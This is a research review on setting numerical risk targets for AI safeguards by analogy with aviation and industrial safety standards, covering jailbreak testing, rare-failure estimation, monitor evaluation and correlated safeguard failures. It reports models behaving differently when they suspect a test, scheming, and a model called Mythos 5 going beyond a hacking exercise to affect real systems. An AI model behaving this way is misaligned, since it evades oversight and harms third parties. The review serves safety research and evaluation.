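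The review covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and revised four more times by July. The first version, from 2023, was meant to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

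In an earlier trial report, in October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and called it "very low". Standards such as MIL-STD-882 define words like "remote" and usually give each a range of probabilities. "Very low" has no such definition or range, so one reader could take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, a difference of a factor of 10,000.

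### What the laws require

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on these company frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how likely such an incident must be.

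SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep a risk below one in 10,000 per year would give the state a definite limit to check, whereas it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk "acceptable".

The EU's AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to take account of both severity and probability. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code, published in July 2025, asks each company to define measurable tiers of risk for its models. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, and the company may add estimates of risk. The company therefore decides where the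 tiers begin, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the probability that the manufacturer has to meet.

### Is aviation the wrong model?

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed numerical limits for frontier AI with AI developers and officials. Some argued that limits like aviation's would be hard to set for AI, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They also have so many uses that nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm.

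Other participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. This answers the complaint about missing accident records, but only partly answers the one about causes. Nuclear engineers could analyze a meltdown as a combination of failures in pumps, valves and power supplies, and they had failure rates for many of these parts from other industries. AI developers have no comparable breakdown. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

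*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the problem using the "catastrophic event space", the full set of disasters to which analysts would assign probabilities. Many of the possible AI disasters have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. A fault tree that omits a branch underestimates the total probability, as the 787's battery analysis did, and a fault tree for AI might omit most of its branches. The paper proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while another estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. This would probably uncover some missing branches, though the paper acknowledges that the method cannot remove the uncertainty.

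These objections are mainly about estimating the risk, while a limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. A government can decide that a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe is too high before anyone knows whether the actual chance is higher or lower. Russell, for example, proposed a limit despite saying in the testimony that it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

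Companies also accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state it. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a stated limit, a company sets its risk tolerance through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine or challenge it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company has relaxed it. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed let the company consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. A numerical limit in the policy would have shown readers how much additional risk such a change allowed.

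This is a good argument for publishing a limit, but it does not settle what to do when nobody can tell whether a system meets it. If the developer has to prove compliance, as Russell wants, a limit of one in 100 million would for now amount to a ban on the systems it covered. Russell would accept that, but a government that wanted the benefits of those systems would not. If the regulator accepts the developer's best estimate, the developer has a strong incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster, so that no one person controls the final estimate.

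Kent proposes agreeing on the limit well before the decision, with help from experts who have no stake in the project. Brookhaven had no agreed limit, and a second group of physicists wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent objected, but the US government had already relied partly on their original paper in allowing the experiments to go ahead.

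## How could an overall risk limit be turned into a target for one AI safeguard?

A developer could start from a tolerable yearly risk, assign part of it to one way of causing harm, and calculate how often the safeguard against that harm may fail. Companies that follow IEC 61508 do much the same for a shut-off valve that protects against pressure surges. The calculation is just as simple for an AI safeguard, but the threat comes from attackers. Nobody has good figures for how often they try, and they learn from one another's attempts.

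### Tolerance, capability and safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers link the risk society will accept, the model's capability and the performance of its safeguards. Regulators would eventually set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for airliners. Until then, developers would set and document their own. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A "key control indicator" is a measurable sign of protection, such as how often testers get round the model's refusals.

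Fixing any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard performance determines the third. For a given tolerance and capability, the safeguards must reach some minimum performance, and a developer that can't achieve it must pause development. Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer will often have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

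*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer must protect a model from theft at a specified security level if the model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The requirement is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent per year. According to a footnote, such numerical links are hard to establish with current methods. Stelling and colleagues would add a safety margin to the thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

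### A worked example

Suppose that a government will tolerate a 10^-4 chance per year of an AI-assisted disaster of a certain size. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer identifies ten pathways to such a disaster and gives each an equal share, 10^-5 per year, much as British regulators divided 10^-7 among a hundred failure conditions. On one pathway, attackers want the model's help to damage a power grid. They make ten serious attempts a year to get past the safeguard, and one successful bypass in a hundred leads to the disaster. If b is the probability that an attempt succeeds:

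10 × b × 0.01 = 10^-5, so b = 10^-4

The safeguard may therefore fail on at most one serious attempt in 10,000. The table shows how this limit changes when the inputs change by a factor of ten.

| Change | Allowed bypass probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10^-4 |
| The government tolerates 10^-5 per year, not 10^-4 | 10^-5 |
| There are 100 pathways, not ten | 10^-5 |
| There are 100 serious attempts a year, not ten | 10^-5 |
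| One bypass in ten leads to the disaster, not one in 100 | 10^-5 |
| All four of these changes | 10^-8 |
| All four inputs change tenfold the other way | 1 |

In the last row, the developer would need no safeguard at all.

Setting the target requires choosing the tolerance and the division into pathways, and estimating the number of attempts and the chance that a bypass leads to harm. If each of the two estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the correct target could be anywhere from 10^-6 to 10^-2.

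The fifth row illustrates the three-way link that Campos and colleagues describe. A more capable model might give attackers better help, so that one bypass in ten led to disaster. The safeguard would then have to be ten times more reliable to keep the risk the same.

The shares need not be equal. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget, and a developer that wants to improve its model's coding might allocate more of it to cyberattacks. If this pathway received half the tolerance, its safeguard could fail on one attempt in 2,000. The other nine pathways would share the other half, so each of their safeguards could fail on about one attempt in 18,000, assuming the same number of attempts and chance of harm.

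The figure of 10^-4 also applies to all the safeguards combined. If some attackers get past the filter but the developer's account monitoring stops nine out of ten of them before they obtain anything useful, the filter can fail on one attempt in 1,000 and the target is still met. This holds only if the monitoring does not tend to miss the same attackers as the filter.

### Per request, per attempt or per year

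If a model answers a billion requests a day, a target of 10^-9 per request allows one failure a day, although the number sounds strict because of its use for airliners.

Almost all of those requests are harmless, so a failure rate averaged over them is a very poor measure of how well a safeguard stops attackers. A safeguard that failed on all ten serious attempts in a year, and on nothing else, would have a failure rate of about 3 × 10^-11 per request. It would easily meet a target of 10^-9 per request while giving no protection on this pathway. The worked example's target of 10^-4 per serious attempt allows one bypass in 1,000 years, or about 3 × 10^-15 per request.

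"Attempt" also needs a definition. An attacker might send 1,000 differently worded prompts. If each had an independent 10^-4 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of any success across the attacker's whole effort at 10^-4, the developer would need to reduce the chance per prompt to about 10^-7.

Campos and colleagues suggest two measures for safeguards against misuse: a score on a jailbreak test, or the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The test score is a probability per attempt, like a probability of failure on demand, and it depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are. The monthly count is a frequency, so it rises when there are more attackers, even if the safeguard is unchanged. It also omits unnoticed bypasses. The count could help a developer check the estimated number of attempts, but it can't replace a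 target per attempt.

### When one bypass works, others follow

The worked example treats attempts as independent, like rolls of a die. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why this is wrong with the example of an AI system that detects phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords. Attackers whose first 100 messages fail use what they have learned to design the 101st. A calculation that assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through.

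Successful methods also spread. At ten attempts a year and a 10^-4 chance of success, somebody finds a working method about once in 1,000 years. Suppose the finder shares it online, and people use it 100 times before the developer blocks it. If each use has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The yearly risk is then about 6 × 10^-4, more than sixty times the pathway's share. The chance that an attempt finds a working method would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^-6 to bring the yearly risk back to 10^-5.

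A weakness in a safeguard therefore behaves like a systematic failure. Every copy of the model has it, and it causes trouble whenever somebody repeats the right prompt. Some randomness remains because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but an attacker can try again. Attackers also search for such prompts deliberately, whereas people usually trigger ordinary software faults by accident.

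The developer can reduce the risk by blocking bypass methods sooner. If people could use the method only ten times, the yearly risk would be about 10^-4, still ten times the pathway's share. The time a bypass stays open is like the interval between inspections for a latent failure on an aircraft, so a useful target would limit both how often bypasses occur and how long they last. A bypass can be harder to detect than a hidden fault in a shut-off valve, which is revealed the next time the valve is needed, because an attacker who has got past a filter has good reason to keep quiet.

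The number of attempts may also depend on the safeguard, because attackers may well prefer a model known to be easy to jailbreak. By contrast, the pressure in a tank does not rise more often when people know that the relief valve is faulty.

### Integrity levels and bands for AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that frontier AI could have an equivalent of safety integrity levels. They think the levels companies already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, could be a starting point, and they want industry standards for the individual hazards these levels cover.

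The companies' levels identify capabilities that call for safeguards, but unlike SILs, they had no measurable requirements for those safeguards when Stelling and colleagues reviewed them. In the worked example, a capability level might help the developer estimate that one bypass in a hundred leads to disaster, but it would not set the 10^-4 target.

An AI version would also have the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini found in SILs for software, because nobody knows what bypass rate a given kind of refusal training achieves against future attackers. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

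They do cite one measured improvement. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that a training technique cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That is roughly a tenfold reduction, the minimum for SIL 1, whereas the safeguard in the worked example has to stop all but one attempt in 10,000.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This would require a developer that had met the target of 10^-4 to make further improvements unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

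Khlaaf rejects fault trees and other methods built for random hardware failures, and prefers to start from MIL-STD-882E because it covers the whole system and not only its parts. The adapted severity classes include radicalisation and discrimination as well as death and injury. In one example, a skin cancer detector misses cancers on darker skin because its training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. Khlaaf codes this hazard 2B, "critical" and "probable", which would be a high risk in the military matrix.

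But Khlaaf doesn't say how to determine the likelihood. Developers design a model's learning process but not what it learns, so they can't infer its behaviour from its design, and the likelihood rating (the B in 2B) is therefore a judgement. The military standard's control categories for software may be easier to apply to AI, because a developer knows whether a model can act without human approval even when nobody knows how often it will make mistakes.

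Khlaaf's more useful proposal for setting a target is to assess each application separately, within stated operating conditions. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft, not vehicles in general. A coding assistant with access to a company's network and a chatbot that answers homework questions may use the same model, but they will attract different attackers and give them different opportunities. So a single bypass target for the model would be too strict for one application or too lax for the other.

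*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing likelihoods in numerical bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures. Bands are a more honest way to record the inputs, but they do not make the result more certain. If an analyst can only place the number of attempts and the chance of harm each within a band whose top is ten times its bottom, the highest possible product is 100 times the lowest.

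### Where the inputs come from

The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI risk organisation SaferAI and outside specialists built nine models of cyberattacks. The models start from an estimate of the risk without AI and break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They calculate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.

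Of 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to estimate how AI would change each number in one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The model had ten inputs to estimate at five levels of AI capability, which corresponded to tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. For each input at each level, the experts were asked to give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

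The researchers connect the inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities each probability depends on. For example, the experts estimated the chance that each step of an attack would succeed if the previous step had succeeded. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input from the range an expert considered plausible and calculates the total yearly loss each time, which produces a range of possible losses.

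The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it. Because consulting experts takes weeks or months, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts for the other eight risk models. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human and Claude estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold difference in the number of attempts would change the worked example's target from 10^-4 to 10^-5. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

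In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also propose using Bayesian networks to combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, and to update the estimate as new evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing.

Modellers have less information about biological misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that chemical, biological and nuclear threats have no shared catalogue of attack steps like MITRE's. The disasters being modelled have not happened, so nobody can check a model's predictions against them. Experts can still estimate how much AI would help with each step, and researchers can test some steps by having volunteers attempt them with and without AI. But modellers must first decide what the steps are, and they may leave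 out one that an attacker would use.

### Does multiplying guesses help?

Critics of this method doubt that multiplying many guessed probabilities is more informative than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. Nearly every input to an AI risk model is an opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can multiply recorded failure rates. The product may also leave out the most important factors, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. And if experts agree on the individual estimates but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the estimates, a choice the modeller has already made for them.

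The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them in the same way. Two experts asked to estimate total yearly damage may picture different attacks. A model with separate inputs also shows where the risk comes from, so defenders can see which step to make harder. Murray and colleagues add that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The modellers accept that combining the answers could erase the gain from narrow questions, and they would like to try both approaches and compare the results.

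The critics are right that how the inputs are combined can matter as much as the inputs themselves. Suppose that in each of nine years there is one serious attempt and a 0.1 per cent chance that a bypass leads to disaster, while in the tenth year a new attack method brings 91 attempts and a 9.1 per cent chance. The averages are ten attempts a year and 1 per cent, as in the worked example. But most attempts come in the year when a bypass is most dangerous, so the true risk is about eight times what multiplying the averages gives.

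Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten possible pairings and ten inputs have 45, and each link needs its own estimate. Workshop participants were sceptical of very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They favoured combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right.

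These models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Jackson and colleagues think a minimum can be good enough for deciding which protective measure to improve first. Two models might give different totals for the damage but the same answer about which measure would help most. But setting a limit calls for cautious, upper-end estimates, because a developer that underestimates the number of attempts will set too lax a target for its safeguard.

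Setting a target for a safeguard requires multiplying several estimates. To work out how often a filter can be allowed to fail, a developer needs more than a direct estimate of yearly damage. They also need to estimate how often people will attack the filter and what happens when they succeed. A short calculation with a few inputs is probably better for this than a model with dozens, and a direct estimate is a useful check on the result. If the calculation puts the risk on a pathway at 10^-5 per year and experts asked directly say 10^-3, the developer should find out why before using either figure to set a target.

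## Could anyone show that an AI safeguard meets a numerical target?

A developer can show within minutes that a filter fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs of a fixed kind, but nobody can yet show this for attempts by skilled attackers. For those attempts, the public evidence does not support even a failure rate of one in ten. The rate is hard to establish because attackers choose their own inputs, the programs that judge outputs make mistakes, models change every few months, and a model may behave differently when it appears to be in a test.

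### What fast tests can show

Engineers can test a text filter far faster than real attacks arrive. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of no more than 10^-4 per test, with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer's computers run 1,000 tests a second, that takes half a minute. A rate of 10^-9 would need three billion tests, or about five weeks. The world's commercial jets have not flown enough hours to support a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour for a single failure condition.

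*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) has already sampled small models on this scale. It drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. Simple text-matching rules, such as checks for swear words, made the labels exact and easy to compute.

The result of such a test applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. The test inputs must also differ enough from one another to count as separate tests. If the 30,000 inputs were 300 requests in 100 similar wordings each, the developer might have little more evidence than 300 tests provide, which is enough to support a target of only 10^-2.

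### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Running a large model billions of times takes a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three very small models. Each method had to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random text. Wu and Hilton first measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They gave each method only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

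The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws the inputs most likely to cause the rare output more often than they normally occur, then scales the results down to correct for this. Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of normal text, and researchers draw it half the time. Each failure they see on it then counts as 10^-6 ÷ 0.5, or two millionths of a failure.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require finding a failing input. It splits the model's internal activity into two parts, records both over 65,000 runs, and recombines them in every pairing. This gives about four billion artificial runs, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

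Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. In a fault tree, a false assumption of independence usually makes the result too low, so such an assumption can make an estimate either too high or too low. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages, for example estimating 10^-6 as six successive steps of one in ten. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. For a safety target, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous kind of error, and Parulekar and Liu accept that a cautious auditor may prefer the method that overestimates.

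A single token is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 answers they could estimate a probability of about 10^-4, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per question, so estimates much smaller than 10^-4 are unconfirmed. The method also requires the model's weights, which most leading developers don't release.

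The unsafe version may also fail differently from the original. If it rarely produces one of the original's kinds of failure, the estimate will probably be too low. Xun and colleagues compared many ways of producing a model's rare responses on demand, including the approach that Angell and colleagues used. None was both efficient and faithful to the responses the original model gives.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolated from the riskiest test questions. They measured each question's chance of producing a harmful answer and found that the highest chances grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the exponent.

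| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^-2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^-1 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten, or one probability band, of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for the riskiest question, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

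The forecasts extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer going from 1,000 test questions to a billion requests a day would have to extrapolate by six. They also assume that questions after release come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers don't adapt.

### Attackers choose the inputs

A safeguard's failure rate on typical inputs does not limit how often it fails when someone searches for inputs that defeat it. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, a factor of 300 million. The lower figure is far too small to check, but the chance often shifted by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who tries many wordings therefore has a chance of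 success closer to the highest of these rates than to the average.

A test's result also depends on how good the testers are. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a monitor that OpenAI had used to flag dangerous behaviour by AI agents (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026). They kept the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the test attempts. The monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5 per cent to 20.8 per cent within one method of producing attempts, and reached 23 per cent with another. A miss rate of 0.5 per cent would put the monitor in the SIL 2 band, but at 20.8 per cent it would not reach SIL 1.

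The same caution applies to the rates that developers publish. In early 2025, Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that new filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks on one of its models from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The lower rate is still 440 times the target of 10^-4 in the earlier worked example, and it applies only to that set of attacks.

AISI has reported how much effort its testers need to get past safeguards, rather than a failure rate. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 advanced systems in two years. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its experts took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold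 improvement. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. So if an "attempt" means several days of work by a team like AISI's, the chance that an attempt would succeed was close to 1.

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a sensible measure of its strength against people. Safes, for example, have ratings for how many minutes they resist an expert with particular tools. But a safeguard that takes 40 times longer to defeat does not make a disaster 40 times less likely. It may stop nearly all casual attackers but hardly any determined ones, so to estimate the reduction in risk, a developer would need to know how many attackers are willing to spend several hours.

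### Judging the answers

Text-matching rules can find swear words, but they can't determine whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Developers usually use another language model to judge such answers, and it also makes errors. Suppose a safeguard fails on one input in 10,000 and the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. In 30,000 tests, the judge will report about 33 failures. Only three of them will be real, but 33 cases are few enough for people to check by hand.

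Failures that the judge misses are a bigger problem, because nobody looks again at the answers it passes. If it misses half of all failures at random, a clean run of 30,000 tests supports an upper bound of 2 × 10^-4 on the failure rate instead of 10^-4, which hardly matters. But if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will provide evidence about that kind. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge does not detect.

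AISI uses an automated monitor to count how often models cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats the counts as lower bounds. A lower bound on failures can show that a safeguard misses its target, but it can't show that the safeguard meets the target.

### A new model every few months

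A developer that replaces a model loses little automated evidence, because it can run the same tests on the new one. Expert testing takes longer to repeat, and operating records are the hardest to replace. The earlier worked example had ten serious attempts a year. At that rate, a version in service for four months would face three or four, and accumulating 30,000 attempts would take 3,000 years. Downer credits the reliability of airliners to slowly changing designs, which AI developers don't have.

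A safeguard can also become less effective while the model stays the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers find new methods and get better tools, so a developer has to keep checking that its measures still work. A test result can therefore go out of date.

Developers carry some confidence over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. But by Littlewood and Strigini's track-record formula, even after ten safe models in a row, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that the next is unsafe.

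### Models that suspect a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a relief valve works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2 did so by examining the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts for the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to results quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes, or even whether it gets better or worse.

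Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but suspects that it is being tested in all but 1,200 of them. Suppose also that only those 1,200 are evidence of how it behaves in use. They support a failure rate of 2.5 × 10^-3, rather than the 10^-4 that all 30,000 would support. This case is pessimistic but not the worst possible, because the 1,200 tests may also differ from real use in some other way.

The effect can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI then investigated with simulated versions of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi,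 Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may be more aware of being tested. We could expect better training to improve behavior in real use too, but greater awareness of tests might not.

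This problem mainly affects safeguards that depend on the model's own conduct, such as refusal training. A small separate filter that only sorts text into allowed and forbidden has much less opportunity to behave differently in a test. Developers therefore have a reason to base a numerical claim on the filter, just as engineers base the claim for a learned controller on the conventional monitor around it.

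### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of 10^-4. But if the second filter misses 30 per cent of the attacks that get past the first, the joint rate is 3 × 10^-3, thirty times higher.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed, so buying the second filter from another company may not help much.

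The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a beta factor and does not measure how often the second model fails when the first does. Studies of monitors provide more direct evidence. Griffin and colleagues developed all their test attempts against other monitors, and many still got past the one they were measuring. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to those of Mythos 5 in other companies' models.

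Dung and Mai (2025) ask the same question about alignment methods, which try to make a model's aims safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they check seven such methods against seven conditions under which a method could fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every method failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one. Their analysis can show which methods are worth combining, but it does not quantify how often the methods fail together.

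AI developers can measure how often two filters fail together if each misses 1 per cent of attacks. Engineers of flight software cannot do this for two programs at 10^-9 per hour, so they have to assume a rate. In 30,000 test attacks, both filters would miss about three if their failures were independent, and about 90 if the joint miss rate were 3 × 10^-3. A developer can therefore test the filters together and use the measured rate instead of multiplying their separate rates. The result still covers only the attacks in the test, and a real attacker who knows about both filters will look for an attack that defeats both.

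Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A strangely worded request that confuses two AI filters has no effect on a limit on who may use the model, because that limit does not depend on interpreting requests. The limit has different weaknesses, such as stolen accounts.

Arguments can also be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's risk report supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify the stronger wording only if they would not all fail for a shared reason. The report lists underestimated evaluation awareness among its limitations, and this could undermine both the current models' favourable test results and the earlier models' apparent good record.

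### What would fleet data look like?

Airlines know how many hours they have flown and can easily tell when a plane has crashed, whereas AI developers have to decide which of their enormous number of records to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had overlooked another group of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

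Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 2 × 10^-5, while four in 481 million is about 8 × 10^-9. Of the 481 million transcripts, 98 per cent showed no sign that the model could have reached a real system, so the lower rate is less comparable to an aviation figure than it looks. The four incidents were also not independent, because they all happened in tests from one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were also off, so neither rate measures how well those safeguards work.

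Counting opportunities for harm, as IEC 61508 counts demands, would be more useful than counting transcripts. But serious attempts are hard to find in ordinary use. If a model receives a billion requests a day and ten requests a year are serious attempts, a random sample of a million requests has about one chance in 36,000 of including one. Developers therefore have to rely on monitors to find them, and the count would leave out the attempts that monitors miss, which matter most.

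Planted test cases could help to estimate the number of real attempts. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted attempts and eight real ones, there were probably about ten real attempts. This works only if the planted attempts resemble the real ones, and Griffin and colleagues say that making a convincing case for this is still an open problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Monitoring may also become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

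Outsiders also need access to the records. US airlines have to report certain failures to the FAA whether or not the manufacturer agrees. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, it had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight", although they say that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. They expect different terms in future.

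### Which band could the evidence support today?

A developer could use a representative sample of requests and a reliable judge to support a failure rate of 10^-4 per request among people who are not trying to get round a filter. If a simple rule can recognise the failure, supporting a rate of 10^-6 would take only three million tests.

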